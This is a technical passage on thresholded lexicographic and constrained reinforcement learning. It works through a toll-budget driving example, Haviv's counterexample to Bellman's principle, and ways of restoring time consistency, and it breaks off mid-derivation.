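Two years after the correction, Geibel wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* that the recursion generally finds a feasible but suboptimal policy. He proposed setting the cap above the threshold, so that more policies that satisfy the threshold pass. With a cap of 10 in the earlier illustration, A scores 5 and B scores 3, and the agent picks A. But an agent that compares capped values now prefers 7 units to 5, although 5 would have been enough. The higher cap also doesn't help the donkey that wants to stand guard, because with a cap of 5, leaving at once scores 4.5 and waiting one step scores 4.05.

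Geibel chose the cap by trial and error. He compared the recursion with three other methods on randomly generated processes of up to 50 states, with a limit on costs. The recursion gave acceptable results, but it was less stable than linear programming and a weighted sum, and it combined the two goals less well. He left open how the recursion performs on the problems it was designed for, which, like the donkey's, require a minimum gain.

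### What Theorem 2.1 requires

Gábor and colleagues also wanted to know when ordered goals allow a Bellman equation at all. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns processes with finitely many states and actions. It uses an operator Q, which takes a value for every state and returns the value of each action one step earlier, and an operator T, which then picks the best action in each state. The conditions are:

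1. The values belong to a complete normed space, as lists of real numbers do.
2. The order ranks any two values, and every bounded set of values has a least upper bound.
3. If a sequence of values keeps improving and converges, its limit is at least as good as its first member.
4. Q is continuous and monotone. Monotone means that better values for the next states never make an action worse.
5. Q is a contraction, so each application shrinks the distance between two sets of values by at least a fixed factor.
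6. T has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of T leads there from any bounded first guess.

If all six hold, the fixed point gives the best value any stationary policy attains from each state, and a stationary policy that is greedy with respect to it is optimal. Policy improvement also works. If following a second policy for one step and the first afterwards improves on following the first throughout, the second policy is at least as good as the first.

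Discounted totals under a strict lexicographic order are monotone, but the cap destroys this property through the same reversal that broke the Memorylessness axiom. The reversal can occur with the donkey's threshold of 3 and γ = 0.9. Suppose that after a meal of 1 unit the donkey can continue in two ways, worth 2.5 and 2.8 in food, and that the second loses more plates. After the meal, the second is better because it provides more food, but before the meal both plans reach the cap, so the first is better because it loses fewer plates. No stationary policy is best from both states, even if we score policies with the capped recursion.

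Gábor and colleagues apply the theorem to the donkey example by arguing that condition 6 holds. They do not check whether the capped operator satisfies condition 4, and it does not.

Their argument for condition 6 also has a gap for strict orders. They take the goals one at a time. The first goal's values converge as in an ordinary problem, and they infer that the set of best actions eventually stops changing, which leaves an ordinary problem for the second goal. But the set can settle on the wrong actions. Suppose γ = 0.5, and one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another gives 0.5 at every step forever. Both are worth 1, so the second goal should decide between them. Starting from zero, the estimate for the second action after n rounds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is always below 1, so the set contains only the first action and the second goal is never used.

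A threshold of 0.9 would solve this particular problem, because both estimates reach it after four rounds. Another remedy is the small positive tolerance that Skalse and colleagues use. They describe the 1998 learning rule as a special case of their own rule, with the tolerance set to zero.

### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

The recursion requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. Q-learning, a standard method for a single goal, works without them by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the learner moves the estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, or TLQ, does this for several goals at once. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic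 Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) divides the method into the following parts.

1. **Value update.** The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward rᵢ for each goal i and arrives in s′. For every goal with a threshold it computes the target min( τᵢ, rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ) and moves Qᵢ(s, a) a fraction of the way towards it. The maximum covers only the actions in s′ that pass the filter for all more important goals. The last goal has no cap.
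2. **Action filter.** The agent narrows down the actions in the current state one goal at a time, as in the method with a tolerance, but keeps those with the highest capped estimate. All actions that reach a threshold tie and stay in. If none reaches it, only the ones that come closest remain.
3. **Final choice.** From the remaining actions, the agent takes the one with the highest estimate for the last goal. While it is learning, it sometimes takes a random action to explore.

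When the values for a lower goal are updated, the maximum must be taken only over the actions that pass the filter. Gábor and colleagues warn against taking it over all actions. The donkey's theft estimate would then be based on standing guard for ever, which the food goal rules out. Because the estimates determine which actions pass the filter, and those actions determine the next estimates, an error in the food values can also distort the theft values.

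Learning from samples adds another error. As Li and Czarnecki point out, the learner observes one next state at a time, so it applies the cap to each sample before averaging. Suppose the donkey eats 3 units and then has an even chance of eating 4 more. The exact recursion gives this plan a value of 5. The learner's targets are min(5, 3 + 4) = 5 in half the runs and min(5, 3 + 0) = 3 in the rest, so its estimate settles around 4 and the plan no longer meets the threshold.

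The 1998 experiments did not test any of this, and Tercan notes that they did not use TLQ. Gábor and colleagues used a different learner, which builds a model of its environment as it goes. It played noughts and crosses with two strictly ordered goals, the result of the game first and its length second. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, this learner avoided defeat in 96 to 100% of the possible endings, compared with 74 to 76% for a learner whose only goal was the result. Its wins were also shorter. Gábor and colleagues attribute the advantage to better exploration, because the second goal made untried moves look attractive. The single-goal learner did about as well once it had an explicit exploration rule.

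According to *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), Vamplew and colleagues introduced the name TLQ in 2011 for a later variant that learns uncapped values and applies the thresholds only when choosing an action. The paper also reports that Li and Czarnecki combined uncapped values with an allowed loss instead of a fixed threshold. With uncapped values, action A in the illustration scores 5 and passes the filter. But the filter still compares future reward with the full threshold in every state, ignoring what the agent has already collected or spent.

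## A trip with a toll budget: when the best action depends on what was spent

A driver crosses the country by motorway and pays a toll on each stretch. The driver's employer refunds the tolls up to a fixed budget, so the driver gains nothing by spending less than the budget but pays for anything above it. Within the budget, the driver wants the most enjoyable destination. Tercan uses this story to explain a fix for planners that ignore past rewards. For the first goal, the reward on each stretch is minus the toll, and the threshold is minus the budget. The second goal has no threshold, and its reward is how enjoyable the final destination is.

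### Scenic road or plain road

Tercan leaves the tolls as symbols, so the numbers here are invented. The budget is 10. The first stretch costs 3 or 8 with equal probability and leads to the same town either way. From there, a scenic road costs 6 and leads to a destination worth 10 in pleasure, and a plain road costs 2 and leads to one worth 4. If the choice of road can depend on the first toll, there are four deterministic policies.

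| Road after a toll of 3 | Road after a toll of 8 | Total tolls | Average toll | Average pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 5 or 10 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Scenic | Plain | 9 or 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Plain | Scenic | 5 or 14 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Scenic | Scenic | 9 or 14 | 11.5 | 10 |

When the threshold applies to each run, every trip must cost at most 10. Only the first two rows meet this limit, and the second gives more pleasure, so the driver should take the scenic road after a toll of 3 and the plain road after a toll of 8. A stationary policy cannot do this, because the state is "town" in both cases. Randomising does not help, because any positive probability of taking the scenic road means that some trips cost 14. The best stationary policy therefore always takes the plain road and gives a pleasure of 4, while a driver who remembers the toll can get 7.

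When the threshold applies to the expected total toll, low tolls on some trips can offset high tolls on others. If the driver takes the scenic road with probability p regardless of the first toll, the average toll is 5.5 + 2 + 4p and the average pleasure is 4 + 6p. The budget allows p up to 0.625, which gives an average pleasure of 7.75. No deterministic policy that meets the budget averages more than 7, even with memory.

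Remembering the toll already paid cannot raise the average pleasure above 7.75, because the average toll and average pleasure depend only on how often the driver takes the scenic road overall. But it can change which trips go over budget. Under the stationary policy, 31% of trips do. If the driver instead always takes the scenic road after a toll of 3, and takes it with probability 0.25 after a toll of 8, both averages stay the same but only 12.5% of trips go over budget. The two policies still rank equally under a threshold on the expected total toll.

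The threshold on each run therefore requires memory, and the threshold on the expected total requires randomisation. The threshold on each run fits the story better, because an employer who refunds up to 10 per trip will not cover 14 just because last week's trip cost 9.

Remembering the tolls does not make the driver time consistent when the threshold applies to the expected total. Suppose the driver reaches the town after a toll of 8 and applies the same threshold to that toll plus the expected tolls for the rest of the trip. Taking the scenic road with any positive probability would then break the budget. The original plan allowed a probability of 0.25 only because trips with a first toll of 3 leave 1 unspent. The right action after a toll of 8 therefore depends on what would have happened after a toll of 3, which is the subject of Haviv's example.

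### Does a deterministic stationary optimum always exist?

Tercan states that some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, and so considers only such policies when discussing Q-learning methods. He justifies this with the standard result for a single goal, but the toll example is a counterexample for thresholded goals. The best deterministic stationary policy gets 4 under both readings, while a policy with memory gets 7 under one reading and a randomised policy gets 7.75 under the other.

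Tercan's thesis also makes the weaker claim that for any policy that uses history, there is an equally good one that does not. This is true for expected totals from a fixed starting state if the policy may randomise, because those totals depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. It is false when the threshold applies to each run.

The stronger claim fails even with randomised policies, because an optimal policy in Tercan's sense must be best from every state. A trip that starts in the town has the full budget of 10, so the best policy from there always takes the scenic road. From the original start, the best stationary policy takes that road with probability 0.625, so no single stationary policy is best from both places.

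The error matters in practice because a Q-learning method that ends with one fixed action per state cannot represent the 7.75 policy, however well it learns its values. The methods in the second half of the thesis adjust action probabilities directly and do not have this restriction.

### Rewards that arrive along the way

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning does worse than 4 or 7 on the toll trip, because it exceeds the budget. In the town it compares the remaining tolls, 6 and 2, with the full budget of 10. Both pass the filter, so it takes the scenic road every time, and the average toll is 11.5. This violates the threshold under both readings, although each reading has policies that satisfy it. The variant with capped values makes the same choice.

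Tercan reports that Vamplew and colleagues documented this weakness in 2011. They compared TLQ with Q-learning on a weighted sum of the goals in three grid worlds whose Pareto fronts had different shapes. A Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution beats on every goal. They examined which parts of the front each method could find, to measure how many different user preferences it could serve.

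TLQ did much better when the front was concave or had most of its solutions on concave stretches. A small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) shows why weights fail on concave fronts. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride within neighbourhood A or B takes one step, as does driving empty between them. The best achievable totals, counting rides in A and then rides in B, are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). No choice of weights selects (1, 1). With equal weights it loses to (3, 0), and shifting weight towards B makes (0, 2) overtake (3, 0) before (1, 1) can. A threshold of one ride in A selects (1, 1), because (3, 0) then ties with it on the first goal and loses on the second.

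Weighted sums did better when rewards could arrive before the end of a run, and the taxi example also shows this. The taxi can achieve (1, 1) by serving one passenger in A, driving to B and serving one there. TLQ never carries out this plan, even if its state includes the number of steps left. After the first ride in A, the filter still requires a whole ride in A from the remaining time. With two steps left or one, only staying in A can provide that, so the taxi ends with (3, 0). TLQ doesn't count the ride already completed, just as it doesn't count the tolls already paid when the toll driver overspends. A weighted sum avoids both errors because it combines the objectives into a single goal, and past rewards don't affect which action is best for that goal.

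If the thresholded reward comes only at the end, nothing has been collected before then, so the remaining allowance is still the full threshold. TLQ worked on one such task, Deep Sea Treasure, in which the agent receives a single treasure when its run ends and has a second goal of finishing in few steps. However, Tercan notes that nobody has turned these results on particular tasks into a guarantee.

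### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Tercan's repair turns the toll problem into one with a single goal on an augmented state.

The new state is a pair (s, c), where s is the current city and c is the unspent budget. The trip starts at (s₀, B), where B is the whole budget. Taking the road from s to s′, which has toll h(s, s′), changes the state from (s, c) to (s′, c − h(s, s′)). The roads and any chance events on them stay the same.

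The new reward is zero until the trip ends. If the driver reaches a final city s′ with c′ left, it is

- p(s′), the pleasure of that city, if c′ ≥ 0
- λc′ if c′ < 0, where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty per unit of overspending.

Every final city must have a positive pleasure value. The ordinary Bellman equation now applies. In the town with 7 left in the budget, the scenic road gives 10 and the plain road gives 4, so the scenic road is better. With 2 left, the scenic road gives −4λ and the plain road gives 4, so the plain road is better. The value at the start is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The policy is deterministic and stationary on the new states, which include the remaining budget, but it depends on history if the states are cities alone.

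Tercan proves that the new reward ranks runs in the same way as the original objective, by comparing any two runs case by case:

1. Both stay within the budget. The original order ignores the difference in tolls and compares pleasure, and the new rewards are the two pleasure values.
2. One stays within the budget and the other does not. The original order prefers the first. Its new reward is positive, while the other's is negative.
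3. Both overspend. The original order prefers the one with lower tolls, which has the smaller debt and so the larger λc′.

In the third case, the new rewards don't quite match the original order. If two runs overspend by the same amount, the original order ranks them by pleasure, but their new rewards are equal.

A larger gap appears when the new reward is used to rank policies instead of runs. A policy produces a distribution over runs, and the agent maximises the average of the new reward, which depends on λ. Suppose the driver has to book a road before setting out, when the first toll is still unknown. Booking the scenic road gives an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4λ) = 5 − 2λ, and booking the plain road gives 4. With λ = 0.25, the driver books the scenic road and overspends on half of all trips. If the threshold applies to each run, the plain road is the right choice for any λ, but the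 new reward selects it only if λ is above 0.5.

So λ is an exchange rate between money and pleasure, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. If there are finitely many policies and some policy never overspends, a large enough λ gives the right answer. How large it must be depends on the smallest average overspend among the policies that overspend, which the designer may not know.

The augmented state also permits a solution without λ. This solution uses two rewards, both given at the end of the run. The first is the smaller of c′ and 0, for the budget, and the second is the pleasure of the trip. It ranks policies by the expected totals of these rewards in strict lexicographic order, so pleasure decides between policies with equal expected debt. Because the cut-off is now applied once, to the finished run, this is exactly the objective with a threshold on each run. Over a fixed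 number of steps, backward calculation then finds a best policy, as it does for any strict lexicographic order.

Tercan warns that the single reward may be hard to learn from, even though it specifies the right policy. Until the agent finds a way to stay within the budget, every final city it knows of has a negative value and every other city looks better, so it may learn to avoid finishing the trip.

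### Pleasure on the road and more than one budget

Tercan offers two extensions for a driver who also enjoys the cities along the way. One records the pleasure collected so far in the state and gives it as a reward at the end if the driver has kept to the budget. The other saves memory by rewarding pleasure as it comes and subtracting a large constant at the end of any trip that overspends.

Tercan leaves the proof for the second version to the reader, and it needs the extra condition that λ is large compared with the pleasure available. The constant must exceed any possible total of pleasure, which keeps overspending trips below the rest. But it is the same for every overspending trip, so it does not help to rank them against each other. With λ = 1, a trip that overspends by 2 and collects 20 in pleasure scores higher than one that overspends by 1 and collects none, although the original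 order prefers the trip that overspends less.

With several thresholds, the planner has to find out which of them can be met together. Tercan suggests starting with the most important threshold and adding the next one each time a satisfying policy is found. For k thresholds, this can mean solving k problems, or fewer with a binary search. It is also hard for a learning agent to tell whether a problem has no solution or is just taking a long time to solve.

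Tercan and Prabhu describe the same search for the case where thresholds apply to expected totals. Each step then solves a constrained decision process instead of a problem on augmented states. If one policy can meet all the thresholds, their order of importance does not matter, and standard constrained methods apply. For a single budget on the average toll, these methods are the natural way to find the probability of 0.625. The planner does not have to store past tolls, but it must work from a fixed starting state and allow random choices.

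### How many states the record adds

The toll example grows only from four places to seven augmented states. In general, tracking the balance can multiply the number of states by the number of possible balances. A map of 1,000 towns with a budget of 200 dollars and tolls in whole cents has up to 20 million combinations of town and unspent money. A second budget would multiply the total again.

McMillen (2006), in *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, works out how much computation a related problem takes. A team of soccer-playing robots tries to win rather than to score as many goals as possible, so it maximises the probability that its total reward reaches a given level within k steps. The augmented state consists of the original state, the number of steps left and the reward so far. If each step's reward is −1, 0 or 1, there are at most on the order of |S|k² augmented states, where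 |S| is the number of original states. Working backwards one time step at a time takes on the order of |A||S|²k² operations, where |A| is the number of actions. Plain value iteration, which updates every state in every round, would take on the order of |A||S|²k⁵.

McMillen's example has three states, for a goal scored, a goal conceded and neither, and three strategies.

| Strategy | Chance of scoring per step | Chance of conceding per step |
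|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Offensive | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Defensive | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The offensive strategy loses a quarter of a goal per step on average, so a team that maximised its expected goal difference would never use it. But a team one goal down with one step left has a 25% chance of equalising with it, compared with 5% with the balanced strategy. A team one goal up should defend. For 100 steps, the three original states become about 30,600, which any computer can handle. At RoboCup 2005, McMillen's team had used hand-written rules for such situations, and the calculation replaces them with an optimal policy for the model.

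This example also shows why the remaining time belongs in the state. A team that is one goal down has reason to attack in the last step, but with most of the match left it can play a less risky strategy and wait for a chance. In the toll example, the town always comes one stretch before the end, so the driver's current city already determines how much of the trip remains.

### Discounting changes the budget

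The toll budget limits total spending, so a toll paid late in the trip counts as much as one paid early. A learner that discounts future tolls cannot express this limit with a fixed threshold. With γ = 0.9, a toll of 10 on the tenth stretch counts as only about 3.9, so the discounted threshold that corresponds to a budget of 10 depends on when the tolls fall due. Tercan notes this dependence on the trajectory and avoids it by subtracting tolls from the balance without discounting.

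If the objective is a discounted total, the agent can still track its remaining allowance, but it has to rescale it at each step. After a toll h, an allowance c becomes (c − h)/γ, measured from the next step. For the toll driver with γ = 0.9, the 7 left after the first stretch becomes about 7.8, and the 2 becomes about 2.2.

As a result, whole-dollar tolls no longer produce whole-dollar balances, so paying the same tolls in a different order can lead to a different state, and far fewer histories share a state. An unspent allowance also grows while the agent waits. A driver with 2 left could afford the scenic road's toll of 6 after eleven idle steps, because 2/0.9¹¹ is about 6.4. For a limit on money or on total exposure to a hazard, this growth would be a mistake in the objective, and giving the agent more memory would not correct it.

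### A Bellman equation with accumulated reward

Peng and colleagues generalise the construction from budgets to any function W of the total rewards. Their agent has T steps and maximises the average of W over runs. Let R be the list of discounted rewards collected so far, and t the number of steps left. The best attainable value satisfies

V(s, R, 0) = W(R),

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1).

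The immediate reward now goes into the record R, and the agent evaluates the record only when no steps remain. The proof works backwards from the last step and shows that nothing about the past matters except the record, so the planner does not have to distinguish between routes that reach the same state with the same totals.

Discounting makes the possible values of R too numerous to list, so the algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of a chosen step size α. With d goals, the running time is on the order of |S|²|A|(T/α)ᵈ. For T = 100 and α = 1, the last factor is ten thousand for two goals and ten billion for five. Calculations for the same number of remaining steps can run in parallel, and Peng and colleagues report that a graphics processor made their program about 560 times faster. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of goals.

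They prove that a small enough α brings the policy within any desired distance of the optimum if W is uniformly continuous, meaning that a small change in the totals always makes only a small change in W. A hard budget does not satisfy this condition. In Tercan's reward, a final balance of 0 earns the full pleasure of the destination, while a balance one cent lower earns a small penalty. The equation still holds for such a reward, but rounding can produce a serious error.

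Suppose the planner rounds the total tolls spent down to a multiple of 5 after every stretch. A first toll of 8 becomes 5. Adding the scenic road's toll of 6 gives 11, which becomes 10, so the trip appears to stay within the budget when it really costs 14. Rounding up is safer, but it can rule out trips the driver can afford. A first toll of 3 then becomes 5, and adding 6 gives 11, which becomes 15. The driver takes the plain road, even though the scenic one would have brought the true total to 9, which is within the budget.

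In one of their experiments, an agent with a damage budget of 2 collects resources in a 15 × 15 grid where a third of the squares contain enemies. It has 20 steps, and its score is the number of resources minus the cube of any damage above 2. Their algorithm averaged 3.4. The best of four alternatives, a form of Q-learning that also takes past rewards into account, scored 1.4, and learning on a weighted sum scored 1.2.

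The cubic penalty is continuous, so the guarantee can apply to this budget, but the budget is softer than a threshold with priority. Exceeding it by one unit of damage subtracts one point, so the agent should accept that in return for two more resources. Exceeding it by two units subtracts 8 points, more than all six resources in the grid are worth. The experiment therefore supports keeping a record of past rewards, but it does not test a budget that always takes priority.

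### The least the driver has to remember

A full record of spending may be more than the driver needs. In the town, 7 dollars left and 9 dollars left are equivalent, because both roads are affordable either way and leftover money has no value. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, published in July, gives a general rule for merging histories in this way. Two histories count as the same if they meet three conditions:

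- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future has the same value after one as after the other.
- They still count as the same after any further step that is common to both.

The third condition ensures that the agent can update the merged record without going back to the full history. Haskell proves that, for given utilities, the merged record is the coarsest one on which the agent can evaluate its preferences recursively. If the set of permitted actions also depends only on this record, a Bellman equation holds on the merged states and gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. If a toll station turned away drivers who had used a certain road earlier, the record would also have to include whether the driver had used that road.

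Which balances can be merged depends on how the objective treats overspending. If all overspending were equally bad, the driver in the town would need to distinguish only three cases: at least 6 left, at least 2 but less than 6, and less than 2. Under Tercan's reward, the penalty depends on the size of the debt, so balances of 3 and 4 must also be distinguished, because the scenic road leads to a different penalty from each. But the best action is the same for both, and the driver can choose a road knowing only whether at least 6 is left. Haskell's record is minimal for computing values, but an agent that already has its policy may need to track less.

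The theorems, which concern a finite number of periods, do not directly cover a hard budget because they assume that preferences are continuous. This assumption rules out the jump at a balance of zero. In Haskell's own example, a target for a person's wealth, the attitude to risk changes gradually around the target level. In a small finite problem like the toll trip, one can check by hand that the merging works, but a general theorem for thresholded lexicographic objectives would need a proof that does not assume continuity.

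Another of the assumptions, dynamic consistency, rules out thresholds on the expected total. It requires that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next event, it is also at least as good beforehand. On this trip, the threshold violates that requirement. After a first toll of 3, always taking the scenic road is better than taking it with probability 0.625, and after a first toll of 8, always taking the plain road is better than the same random plan. But before the first toll is known, the random plan beats the plan that takes the scenic road after a 3 and the plain road after an 8, by 7.75 to 7.

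## Haviv's example: when the best action depends on the starting point

On the toll trip, the best road depends on how much money the driver has already spent. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) describes an agent that has used up nothing before its only decision, yet the best decision still depends on where the run started. The example has exactly one optimal policy, which violates Bellman's principle.

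### One decision with two answers

The process starts in state x, where the agent has no choice. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the agent chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. Each chain is a group of states that the process never leaves, and some of these states are bad. The process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over all runs.

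| Chain | How the process gets there | Time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from x | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | Action a at y | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | Action b at y | 10% | 20 |

(The reward in chain 1 does not affect the choice, and 0 is an arbitrary figure.)

An agent planning at x has to count the time in chain 1. With action a, the average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit. With action b it is 15%, so the agent has to choose a. Choosing at random, which helped the toll driver, does not help here because any chance of taking b pushes the average above 12.5%. For a run that starts at y, a gives 5% and b gives 10%. Both meet the limit, and the reward for b is twice as large.

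In a thresholded lexicographic version, the first goal is minus the share of bad time, with a threshold of −0.125, and the second goal is reward. From x, a is worth (−0.125, 5) and b is worth (−0.15, 10), so a wins because only a meets the threshold. From y, a is worth (−0.05, 10) and b is worth (−0.1, 20). Both exceed the threshold, so their first values are both clipped to −0.125, and b wins on reward. These values are long-run averages, but they become expected totals if each run ends on entering a chain and receives that chain's two values once. Starting at x mixes each option 50–50 with chain 1, so the reversal violates the Independence axiom.

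No stationary policy is uniformly optimal, because a stationary policy that is best from x never takes b at y, and one that is best from y always does.

Time consistency fails as well. An agent that plans at x intends to take a at y, but it switches to b if it reaches y and applies the same threshold there. The average bad time over runs from x then rises to 15%, a fifth above the limit, although b met the limit when the agent chose it.

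Neither goal causes the inconsistency on its own, since each is an expected value with its own Bellman equation. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) notes that constraining one expected value while optimising another can still produce a time-inconsistent problem.

### What the agent would have to remember

Adding the remaining budget to the state solved the toll problem, but it would not rule out b here. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of budget, which would be unspent at y whether the run started at x or at y, because an agent that comes to y from x has not visited any bad states. The two cases differ because the agent that started at x could have entered chain 1 but did not.

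The agent could remember its starting state instead. The policy "at y, take a if the run began at x and b if it began at y" is best from both states. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that such a policy requires a separate solution for each starting state, which becomes impractical when there are many. Remembering the starting state also does not restore time consistency, because an agent that began at x and re-evaluates its plan at y still finds b better.

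Averaging over starting states does not remove the difficulty. Grand-Clément notes that, with a single goal, a policy that is optimal for a random start is optimal from every state, provided every state has some chance of being the start. Suppose a share q of Haviv's runs start at x and the rest start at y, and the limit applies to the average over all runs. If q is at most 0.5, always taking b meets the limit. If q is 0.8, the best policy takes b half the time, because runs from x then average 13.75% bad time, runs from y average 7.5%, and the overall average is 12.5%. Both policies break the limit for runs that start at x, but the lower bad time of runs from y keeps the overall average within it.

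*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example of the same effect with discounted totals. An agent in the left state can stay there for zero reward and zero utility, or move right for a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. In the right state it receives 1 of each at every step. The expected total utility must not fall below zero. With a discount factor below 0.5, the later gains cannot make up for the −1, so an agent that always starts on the left has to stay there. If half of the runs start on the right, their positive utility offsets the loss, and the agent should always move right when it starts on the left.

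*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains that this happens because the agent cannot choose the best actions for different states independently under a shared limit. In the paper, agents need equipment such as trucks and forklifts. Adding the equipment to the state makes the number of states grow rapidly, as adding toll budgets does.

Tercan and Ozay offer a check that takes less computation. It uses the solution from one starting point to bound what a planner could gain by solving the problem again from another. Their method sets a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity. In Haviv's example, b brings 10 more reward than a but adds 5 percentage points of bad time, so from x the smallest penalty that makes a as good as b is 2 per point. The method then bounds the reward from y by adding 2 for each point of unused allowance. Action b gives a reward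 of 20 and leaves 2.5 points unused, so the bound is 25, compared with a true best of 20. In their numerical tests, this bound was tighter than two alternatives.

If the weight on bad time were fixed from the outset, the problem would have a single goal and Bellman's principle would hold. With a weight above 2, the agent would take a from both starts, and with a weight below 2 it would take b from both. Only a weight of exactly 2, where the actions tie, is compatible with the right action for each start.

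Haviv's version also depends on the chains being separate. If the process kept returning to the same states wherever it began, a plan's long-run share of bad time would be the same from x and y. Christensen and Lindensjö (2019), in *Moment constrained optimal dividends*, make this point about an insurance company that limits how often it pays dividends. The company's best plan depends on its starting capital under discounted totals, but not under long-run averages.

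### The same plan under a changed limit

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the plan made at x does remain optimal at y, if the limit changes on the way. Let B be the limit at x, P(s) the probability of moving from x to s, and W(s) the average share of bad time from s under the optimal plan. The limit at y is then what remains after the other branches have taken their part, divided by the probability of reaching y:

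B_y = ( B − Σₛ≠ᵧ P(s) W(s) ) / P(y).

In Haviv's example, chain 1 uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025. The process reaches y in half the runs, so the limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action a just meets this limit and b does not.

This works in general for the same reason it works with a single goal. If a policy earned more from y without exceeding B_y, following it from y onward would also improve the original plan and keep the average from x within B.

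The theorem restores a form of Bellman's principle, but the new limit can seem arbitrary to an agent at y because it depends on chain 1, which that agent can never enter. If chain 1 were 15% bad instead of 20%, the limit at y would be 10% and b would be the right choice. If it were 25% bad, the limit at y would be zero and neither action would meet it. Chong and colleagues consider this dependence a legitimate concern, and they give a second example in which their repair has a worse effect.

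### A lottery winner with nothing to lose

In this example a person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or do without. The person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average over winning and losing. Chow and Pavone use the example with these numbers, though they call both risky choices squandering:

| Outcome | Choice | Time broke | Enjoyment |
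|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 100% | 50 |
| Win | Save | 5% | 30 |
| Lose | Buy the yacht | 40% | 20 |
| Lose | Do without | 20% | 10 |

Losing is by far the likelier outcome, so a plan that always buys the yacht after a loss breaks the limit. If the loser does without, the limit for the winner is

( 0.3 − (1 − ε) × 0.2 ) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

A smaller chance of winning makes this limit looser. The limit is 120% of the time when ε = 0.1 and 10,020% when ε = 0.001. The winner can then squander everything, because such a rare event hardly affects the average.

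Chong and colleagues say that squandering is optimal if ε is below 1/11, but with the numbers in the table, the bound is 1/8. The winner's limit on the probability of being broke is 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which reaches 1 at ε = 1/8. Squandering meets any limit of 1 or more, because a probability can't exceed 1. At ε = 1/11, the limit is already 1.3.

The example also assumes that the plan makes no random choices. Compared with saving, squandering after a win adds 20 to enjoyment and 95 percentage points to the time broke. The yacht adds 10 to enjoyment and only 20 points to the time broke, so it gives more enjoyment per point. With ε = 0.1, the best random plan has the winner save and the loser buy the yacht with probability about 0.64. Its average enjoyment is 17.75, compared with 14 if the winner squanders and the loser doesn't buy the yacht. The formula now gives the winner a limit of exactly 5%.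 The winner's limit can therefore be anything from 5% to 120%, depending on the plan for the loser.

Allowing random choices removes the freedom to squander money, but the underlying problem remains. The loser is now broke almost 33% of the time on average, above the 30% limit, and the winner's careful behaviour offsets the excess.

Chow and Pavone describe a related case in which the limit applies to the variance of the total cost. An agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Under one policy it then incurs 10 more in either case, so its total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to use a second policy, which adds 20 after a first cost of 0 and 10 after a first cost of 10, so that the total is always 20. After a first cost of 0, the agent therefore deliberately incurs 10 more than necessary to match the total it would have had after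 a first cost of 10.

### Six ways out, and a conflict none of them removes

In Haviv's example, keeping runs from x within the 12.5% limit requires action a at y, but getting the most reward within the limit for runs from y requires action b. Any resolution must either let the choice at y depend on the starting state or give up one of these aims.

| Approach | Choice at y after starting at x | Choice at y after starting there | Average bad time from x |
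|---|---|---|---|
| Replan with the same limit | b | b | 15% |
| Commit to the first plan | a | b | 12.5% |
| Carry a remaining allowance | a | b | 12.5% |
| Limit every path | No policy meets the limit | b | – |
| Limit only what the choice at y controls | b | b | 15% |
| Require the limit from both x and y | a | a | 12.5% |
| Equilibrium, if the limit need not hold at x | b | b | 15% |

**Commitment.** In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz described two sensible responses for a person who foresees that he will later abandon today's plan. He can bind himself to the plan, or he can choose the best plan among those he will follow. An agent that binds itself at x takes a at y, which gives the best result from x. A planner can compute such a plan by linear programming, as Tercan and Ozay describe, with the frequency of each action in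 each state as an unknown.

The committed agent cannot reconsider. At y it accepts a reward of 10, although b would yield 20 and meet the limit as stated. The plan can also go out of date. If the agent learned on the way that chain 1 was only 15% bad, b would be right even by the standard set at x, but the agent would still take a because its plan was fixed in advance. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, regard this as the main drawback of commitment, especially over long periods. They want a learning agent that acts for a person to be able to revise its plan as the environment changes.

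**A remaining allowance.** Chow and Pavone add the current limit to the state and let the agent choose the next limits along with each action. In a version that maximises reward, let ℓ be the current limit, u an action, d(s, u) its immediate risk, and ℓ′(s′) the limit that will apply if the next state is s′. Then

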